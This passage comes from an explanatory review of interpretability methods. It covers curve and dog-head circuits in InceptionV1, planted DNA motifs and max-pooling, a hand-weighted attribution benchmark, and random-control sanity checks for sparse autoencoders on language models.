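Every step is harder for more complex features. A curve can be described with a few parameters, but a dog's head varies in pose, breed, lighting and expression. Olah and colleagues suggest using a 3D model to generate dog heads from different angles, but acknowledge that such tests take a lot of effort for abstract features. The choice of drawings can also mislead. When tested with drawings, neuron 4a:406, one layer after 3b:379, looks like a curve detector with confusing responses at two other angles. In photographs, it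 responds to the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle, so the team thought it made more sense as a detector of tilted circles.

Olah and colleagues expect the weights to remain useful where drawing stimuli becomes impractical. They traced a dog-head detector through four layers and found separate pathways for heads facing left and right, which inhibit each other before later neurons combine them. An editing experiment gave this kind of analysis some support. Olah reports that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals that faced right. But reading a circuit requires correct labels for the neurons in earlier layers, and those labels are hard to use when neurons are polysemantic. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections.

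Later studies have applied parts of the method to other networks. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) made radial tuning curves for features of vision transformers by drawing curves of varying angle and curvature in each patch of an image. For each angle, it kept only the highest activation over all patches and curvatures. The plots show which orientations a feature prefers, but a feature that responds to just one curvature could look the same as one that responds to many. They therefore test the family claim better than the generality claim.

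Fel and colleagues used made stimuli to study the lighting of a scene, which is harder to isolate in photographs. They rendered twelve 3D models while moving an artificial sun around and above them, and recorded one block's activity in the vision model DINOv3. The activity followed the true brightness at every height of the sun. Because they controlled the light directly, this is much better evidence than a collection of bright photographs would be, but it does not explain how the network computes brightness.

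For high-level categories, researchers have replaced hand-building with automatic pruning. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* removes connections that a category's output unit doesn't seem to need, then tests how well the remaining circuit performs in place of the original. The median circuit reached 85% of the unpruned network's score with 5% of the connections. But with about 13% of the connections left, the median peak was 188% of the unpruned score. A circuit that scores so far above the original is not a close copy of it, so a high score does not show that the pruned circuit works the same way.

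Pruning also leaves the remaining weights at their trained values, and a person may understand none of them. Training a network with most of its weights at zero makes its circuits easier to read, but keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights is still difficult. Nobody yet seems to have built a circuit by hand for anything as complex as a dog's head, as has been done for curves.

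## Testing the tests: known answers and random controls

A label can pass a test because it is right or because the test is easy. To tell which, researchers can run the test on units whose correct label they already know, as Oikarinen and colleagues did with final-layer units. They can also run it on a network or an interpretability tool with some parts randomized, as Adebayo and colleagues did for attribution maps. The score from this random control shows how much of the real score could arise without learning.

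### Planted motifs in DNA

Known answers are rare for hidden units, but genomics provides some. Proteins called transcription factors help switch genes on and off by binding to short DNA patterns called motifs, many of which are catalogued in the public database JASPAR. A network that reads DNA receives four numbers for each position, with a 1 for the letter present (A, C, G or T) and 0 for the others. A first-layer filter 19 positions wide is therefore a 4×19 grid of weights, which an analyst can compare with a motif. Many studies had treated a match between the two as a sign that the network had learned real biology.

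In *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, Koo and Eddy (2019) tested this on synthetic data. They generated 25,000 random sequences of 200 letters and planted one to five motifs in each, drawn from the motifs of 12 transcription factors. They trained networks to recognise which of the 12 were present. The main networks all had 30 first-layer filters of width 19 but differed in max-pooling, which divides each activation map into windows and keeps only the highest value in each. To see what a filter had learned, Koo and Eddy collected the stretches of DNA that activated it strongly, counted the letters at each position, and used a standard program to look for matching motifs.

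| Pooling window after the first layer | Accuracy (AUC) | Filters matching any JASPAR motif | Filters matching a planted motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no pooling) | 0.972 | 24.0% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 0.955 | 45.3% | 12.7% |
| 10 | 0.964 | 98.7% | 97.3% |
| 25 | 0.973 | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| 100 | 0.958 | 88.7% | 88.0% |

The networks with windows of 1 and 25 were equally accurate, but almost none of the filters matched a planted motif when the window was 1, and almost all did when it was 25. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the first-layer filters detect whole motifs.

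The table also shows that matching filters to a catalogue can mislead. Without pooling, about a quarter of the filters matched a motif in JASPAR, but nearly all of these matches were to motifs that Koo and Eddy had not planted. With real DNA, nobody has a complete list of the correct motifs, so an analyst could easily report such matches as discoveries.

Koo and Eddy explain the effect of pooling with two filters that detect the fragments CAC and GTG. Suppose the network must distinguish CACGTG, GTGCAC, and a version of CACGTG with three arbitrary letters in the middle. With a pooling window of 3, the second layer receives enough information about position to tell them apart. With a window of 20, its input can be the same for all three, and the network can then be accurate only if its first-layer filters learn whole motifs. If later layers can assemble the fragments, the error is already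 low, so extending the filters to whole motifs would reduce it very little.

Two more networks support this explanation. One had a window of 50 that moved only two positions at a time, so it produced as many numbers as a network with a window of 2 but blurred their positions. Of its filters, 89.3% matched planted motifs. The other had a window of 2, but its second-layer filters were only one position wide, so they could not combine neighbouring fragments. Here, 74.7% matched, compared with 0.7% in the ordinary network with a window of 2.

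The network without pooling had also learned the motifs, but in its second layer, where 84.7% of the filters matched a planted motif. An analyst who looked only at the first layer would wrongly conclude that the network did not represent the motifs.

The pattern was similar on real DNA for the same 12 transcription factors. Without pooling, 2.0% of first-layer filters matched a motif of the relevant proteins, compared with 74.7% with a pooling window of 25. The network without pooling was slightly more accurate, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.626 versus 0.580. Increasing the number of filters from 30 to 120 raised the pooled network's score to 0.637, so the design with readable filters did not have to be less accurate.

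Koo and Ploenzke (2021), in *Improving representations of genomic sequence motifs in convolutional networks with exponential activations*, achieved a similar effect by replacing the ReLU after the first layer with an exponential function. The exponential greatly amplifies strong signals, along with any noise that a filter lets through. Later layers have trouble correcting this noise, so the filters have to respond to motifs and little else.

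These results suggest caution in interpreting filters that match no known motif. *Deep learning models predict regulatory variants in pancreatic islets* reports that, on average, only 29 of a network's 320 first-layer filters matched known motifs, while 177 were informative for its predictions. It suggests that the networks found potentially new motifs. Some of the unmatched filters may instead detect fragments of motifs that later layers combine. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) concludes that first-layer filters do not reliably learn motifs unless the network's design strongly encourages it, for example through large pooling windows.

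### Networks with weights set by hand

Planting a feature in the data does not guarantee that a trained network will use it. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A test that assumes the network uses every planted feature would penalise an attribution method for correctly giving the centre no credit.

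They therefore set the network's weights by hand as well. The network identifies which of several colours covers the most pixels in an image. It first needs to recognise exact colour values, which it does with ReLUs:

I_(>i)(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

I_N(x) = ReLU(I_(>N−1)(x) − I_(>N)(x))

For whole numbers, the first function is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise, so the second is 1 only when x equals N. A pixel with red, green and blue values (r, g, b) has the target colour (R, G, B) if

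C(r, g, b) = ReLU(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2)

equals 1, which requires all three values to match. Later layers count the matching pixels. Every pixel in a coloured patch therefore matters equally, and background pixels do not matter at all.

Integrated gradients failed the test with a black reference but passed when the reference had the background colour. Much of this follows from the formula, which assigns zero to any pixel that matches the reference. In real photographs, we don't know in advance which pixels are irrelevant, so we can't use them to choose the reference. DeepSHAP, a relative of DeepLift, found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. This is a serious fault if an analyst wants to know whether a pixel raised or lowered the score.

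Zhang and colleagues also used the network to check the insertion and deletion tests. They ranked attribution methods by how well they identified the relevant pixels, then compared that ranking with the ones insertion and deletion gave. The rank correlations were 0.42 for insertion and 0.61 for deletion. When they added random connections that made the network respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, the correlations fell to 0.02 and 0.47. Trained networks can also respond unpredictably to edited images, so small differences on these tests are weak evidence that one map is more faithful than another. Some of the differences between layers in *Smooth Deep Saliency* are this small.

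This network, which counts coloured pixels, is much simpler than a trained classifier, even though it has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters. Failing on it shows that a method is not reliable for every network of its type, but a method that passes could still fail on others, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

### Planted directions for sparse autoencoders

The same approach can test whether sparse autoencoders find the directions that a layer uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activations by adding up directions they had chosen themselves:

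x = Σ b_i c_i f_i

Here f_i is one of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, b_i is 1 if that direction is active and 0 if not, and c_i is its strength. About 20 directions were active at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents, with a target of 20 active at once, so their settings matched the data.

The team compared four designs that limit the number of active latents in different ways. TopK keeps the k highest latents for each input. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can have more active latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka trains progressively larger nested groups of latents.

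The first measure was explained variance:

1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

where x̂ is the SAE's approximation of x. It is 1 for a perfect approximation and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average. The second was the share of planted directions that the SAE recovered, based on the cosine between each planted direction and the closest decoder direction. A cosine of 1 means that two directions are the same, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

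When all directions were equally frequent, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a cosine above 0.8 with any latent.

When some directions were much rarer than others, as the team expects in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

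Even the wrong directions can approximate vectors well, because 3,200 directions cover a 100-dimensional space fairly densely. Among 3,200 random directions, the closest to any given vector typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with it, and a combination of 20 directions can come much closer.

The low recovery rates in the second setting look less dramatic once frequency is taken into account. The frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The most frequent share q of the directions then supplies about

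1 − 10^(−4.3q)

of all activations. For q = 0.08 this is 55%, and for q = 0.43 it is about 99%. The directions that TopK missed were therefore mostly ones that hardly ever occurred. Rarity cannot explain the failures in the first setting, however, where every direction was active in one input out of 160.

Explained variance may still help to compare designs. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the experiment on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark of artificial data with more realistic correlations between features. With 20 active latents, the results were:

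| Design | Explained variance | Average cosine between planted directions and closest latents |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

Both measures rank the four designs in the same order, but without the second column, an explained variance of 0.80 would look like success. How far these figures apply to language models depends on how closely the models' features resemble the planted ones, which nobody yet knows.

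### Freezing parts of an autoencoder

Language models have no list of correct directions, so Korznikov and colleagues turned to random controls. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, along with three restricted versions:

- a frozen decoder, in which the directions that latents add to the layer stay at their random starting values
- a frozen encoder, in which the directions that determine when latents activate stay at their random starting values, while the thresholds and the decoder can still learn
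- a soft-frozen decoder, in which each direction can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start

They compared these on explained variance, interpretability, probing and editing. To score interpretability, they had GPT-4o mini describe each latent from the texts that activated it most, then had a second copy use the description to predict which of 100 new texts activated it. The probing score measured how well a simple classifier could recognise a concept, such as positive sentiment, from the single latent that best distinguished it. For editing, they replaced some latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", which should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language people speak there.

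The headline results were 0.87 for the controls against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But these do not all come from the same control. The interpretability and editing scores belong to the soft-frozen decoder, and the probing score to the frozen decoder. The full results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B show that no control matched the ordinary SAE on everything:

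| Score | Ordinary SAE | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| Editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

The ordinary SAEs also beat the controls more often than readers might expect from the headline result. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, their lead was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of one-latent probing, and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing. Each version had only three training runs, so a difference that is not significant may still be real.

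### How much can a soft-frozen decoder learn?

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen decoder almost certainly does not align with any particular feature. They calculate that the chance of any of the 73,728 random starts having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. The calculation is correct, but a latent can carry useful information about a feature without aligning with it that closely.

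In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about

1/√2304 = 1/48 ≈ 0.02

A soft-frozen latent that starts at the random direction d₀ can move to

d = 0.8 d₀ + 0.6 u

where u is any direction at right angles to d₀. If u is a feature of the language model, the latent's cosine with that feature rises from 0 to 0.6, about 29 times the typical cosine between random directions. The soft-frozen decoder is therefore a restricted learner, and its good scores do not show that random directions are enough.

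The team also tried stricter limits. Adding the frozen decoder with the same kind of random start completes the series:

| Minimum cosine with the random start | Highest cosine with a chosen u | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
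| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Explained variance and editing drop sharply between the last two rows, where the decoder goes from soft-frozen to fully frozen. This suggests that even small movements away from the random start matter a great deal for both metrics. One-latent probing, however, is slightly higher for the frozen decoder than for any of the soft-frozen ones.

A further problem is that the encoder can learn freely in both of the decoder controls. The encoder determines which texts activate a latent, and the interpretability test depends on this. A frozen decoder is therefore a poor control for a claim about what a latent detects. The frozen encoder is a better control, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7 on a test where guessing gives 0.5. For editing, which depends on what latents add to the layer, the frozen decoder is the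 more relevant control. It scored 0.554, well below the ordinary SAE's 0.720.

An edit that does nothing should get an editing score of about 0.5, because the score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone. At layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama, ordinary SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. One control on Llama learned nothing, with an explained variance of 0 and probing at chance level, yet still scored 0.485 on editing. The controls' similar scores at these layers therefore show mainly that the edits rarely worked for any version.

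The evidence against one-latent probing is stronger. With a frozen encoder, the best latent still reached 0.638 at layer 12 of Gemma, keeping more than 60% of the ordinary SAE's lead over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that, among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. They present their results as a criticism of current tests, not as a verdict against SAEs.

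### Autoencoders trained on random language models

Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions with random weights, including the models' original states before training. In a further control, they replaced the numbers that represent each token with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

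Heap and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B write labels for 100 latents per SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was larger in the smaller models, and they mention an earlier study in which such scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models.

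These labels can be accurate. A random network that receives the same numbers whenever "cat" appears can produce similar activations each time, and an SAE can find a latent that responds to them. "The word cat" is then an accurate label, but it describes a pattern that was already in the input.

Heap and colleagues looked for a measure that would detect this difference. They calculated the share p_t of a latent's total activation that falls on each token t, and then the entropy

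H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as we would expect if later latents represent more abstract patterns. In random models, entropy was usually lower and did not rise in this way.

The noise control also had high entropy, so high entropy alone is not a sign of learning either. The control's latents responded to many tokens, with no pattern that a label could describe. A latent is better evidence of learning when it responds to many different tokens and its label predicts its activity than when only one of these is true.

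### Stability across training runs and paraphrases

If a latent reflects something real in the language model, we might expect another SAE trained on the same model to find it too. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations from 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They paired the latents by encoder direction and by decoder direction, and counted a pair as a strict match if both methods produced it and both cosines were above 0.7.

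For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents with a strict match rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Explained variance and similar measures of approximation are easier to satisfy. The smaller SAEs preserved the language model's predictions nearly as well as the reference did. Interpretability scores did not improve steadily with more data. An SAE can therefore do well on standard tests even when most of its latents have no close equivalent in the reference.

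Weak matches can be misleading. In one pair with low similarity, the latent from the small SAE responded to the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, while the latent matched to it responded to mathematical formatting. In a pair with high similarity, both latents responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs.

Even these match rates may be inflated. Two of the three example pairs have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random values. Shared starting values would make the final latents more alike. Ghosh and colleagues also cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts learned substantially different latents.

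According to the same review of earlier work, Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents tend to lie in small groups of dimensions that do recur from run to run, so poor reproducibility does not mean that the latents are noise. This could happen with curve detectors. If a layer represents the angle of a curve continuously, two SAEs may divide the circle of angles at different points. Their individual latents would then differ but lie in the same space.

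A latent can also be unstable within one SAE. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often a latent that is active on a text stays active when someone rewords the text without changing its meaning:

S_i = average of P(latent i is active on x′), over texts x that activate it and paraphrases x′ of x

They studied TopK SAEs on GPT-2. For rare latents, those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, this sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as the number of latents allowed to be active at once rose from 32 to 128. The total number of latents made little difference. At the largest size, going from 32 to 128 active latents improved the approximation error from 1.35 to 0.89, even though sensitivity got worse.

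The cause seems to be the cut-off. Suppose an SAE keeps the two highest-scoring latents, and the top three scores are 5, 1.02 and 1.01. A slight change in wording could swap the last two, turning one latent off and the other on, although the evidence for each has hardly changed. Huang and colleagues found that 94.1% of the active latents closest to the cut-off were no longer active after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. Training the SAE to keep active latents ranked above their closest competitors raised the sensitivity of rare latents by 8.83 percentage points.

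Low sensitivity matters most for labels that describe meaning. A latent labelled "the word happy" should switch off when a paraphrase uses "glad" instead, but one labelled "expressions of happiness" should stay active.

### Interpreting a control

Bayes' rule gives a simple way to think about these controls:

odds after the test = odds before × P(score | claim is true) / P(score | claim is false)

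A random control helps estimate the fraction's denominator. If SAEs on random models reach a given score about as often as SAEs on trained models, the fraction is close to 1, and the score is little evidence for or against the claim that a latent reflects learning. The analyst then needs a different test, such as measuring how many tokens activate the latent.

If the real network clearly scores better than the control, the score depends on something the control lacks, so the conclusion depends on which control was used. Beating a frozen encoder suggests that learning when latents activate matters, and beating a frozen decoder suggests that learning what they add to the layer matters. Neither result shows that a particular label is correct. The label "clock" for InceptionV1's curve neuron would probably score far better than the same label for a neuron in a random network, even though the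 drawn curves showed that the label was wrong.
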